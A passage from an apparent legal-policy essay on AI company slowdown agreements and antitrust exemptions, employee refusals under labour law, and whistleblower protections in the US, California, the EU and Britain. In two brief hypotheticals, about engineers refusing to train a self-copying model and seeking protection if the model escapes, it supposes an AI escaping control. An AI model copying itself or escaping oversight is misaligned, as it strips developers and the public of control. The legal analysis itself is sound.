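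The companies later seem to have asked for more, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had already tried to attach an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

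The suspicion is as reasonable here as with licensing. But an exemption could require a government official to approve each agreement and an outsider to check it, much as the dental board needed a supervisor. I think a narrow exemption on those terms would be better than leaving companies to guess, though it looks unlikely soon because the administration calls the idea "moat-digging".

### Refusing as employees

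The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven machinists whom a company had fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

The act can cover well-paid researchers, but it excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment in exercising powers such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. An engineer who trains models and has no staff is probably covered. A team leader who allocates work among four colleagues may not be, so the company could legally fire that person for joining the same protest. Someone who directs fifty AI agents but no people shouldn't count as a supervisor, because the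 agents aren't employees, but a court may have to settle that.

The act is least likely to cover the few people who decide which experiments to run, and their refusal would hurt a frontier company most.

The employees' reason for refusing matters too. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that employees can campaign on political issues that affect them as employees, but said that at some point the connection to their jobs becomes too remote for the law to protect them. The National Labor Relations Board, which administers the act, applied that limit in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), after two nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat. The board held that the law didn't protect them because they were worried about the patients, not about their own working conditions.

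If twenty of the start-up's engineers refuse to train a self-copying model because it could endanger the public, the board might well treat them the same way. They could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but the same is true of people who don't work there. Their case is stronger if they ask for something about their own jobs, such as a right to decline certain assignments or protection from blame if the model escapes.

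Employees can also lose protection because of how they refuse. Those who turn down one project while drawing full pay for others are usually on a partial strike, which the act doesn't protect. To be protected, they would have to stop work altogether. If they strike over pay or policy, the company may hire permanent replacements, although strikers who offer to return have a claim on later vacancies. The law therefore prevents some dismissals but does little to stop the company from finding substitutes.

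Employees of rival companies can support each other under the same act, as the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" did. They take a greater risk if their executives join in, because the antitrust exemption for strikes doesn't cover a union that combines with employers to restrict competition. Researchers could lawfully demand a slowdown from their employers, but it might become illegal if several companies agreed to it together.

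### What whistleblower laws cover

An employee who can't stop a project may still be able to report it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law to protect AI safety reports specifically, though other laws are broader in some respects.

| Law | People it covers | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate |
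| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with a substantial public danger | Federal officials, Congress and supervisors |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in limited cases, the press |
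| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Employees and many other workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the work is legal | The employer, regulators and, in limited cases, the press |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act probably doesn't cover a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon, because assessing safety incidents wasn't his job. Its list of people an employee may tell also omits outside evaluators such as METR, whose contacts with staff were at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

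All four measures are about passing on information. California separately protects employees who refuse to break the law, but most dangerous AI research is legal, so an engineer who reports such research and then refuses to do it may be protected only for reporting it.

### How Britain differs

British competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, but it allows some that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. In 2023 the competition regulator published guidance that lets companies cooperating on climate change count benefits to all British consumers, not only their own customers. Similar guidance on AI safety would let companies count some avoided deaths as benefits that an American court would ignore.

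British unions can organise strikes without being sued only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to block a broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this wasn't a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term that excused staff from such broadcasts. DeepMind's organisers have asked for something similar, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. But a senior judge later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment one just by demanding a new contract term.

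Britain also gives employees a limited right to refuse work that endangers other people. An employer can't dismiss someone for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "others" included the public. An AI engineer could cite this case, but would have to convince a tribunal that it was reasonable to believe the danger from an unfinished model was imminent.
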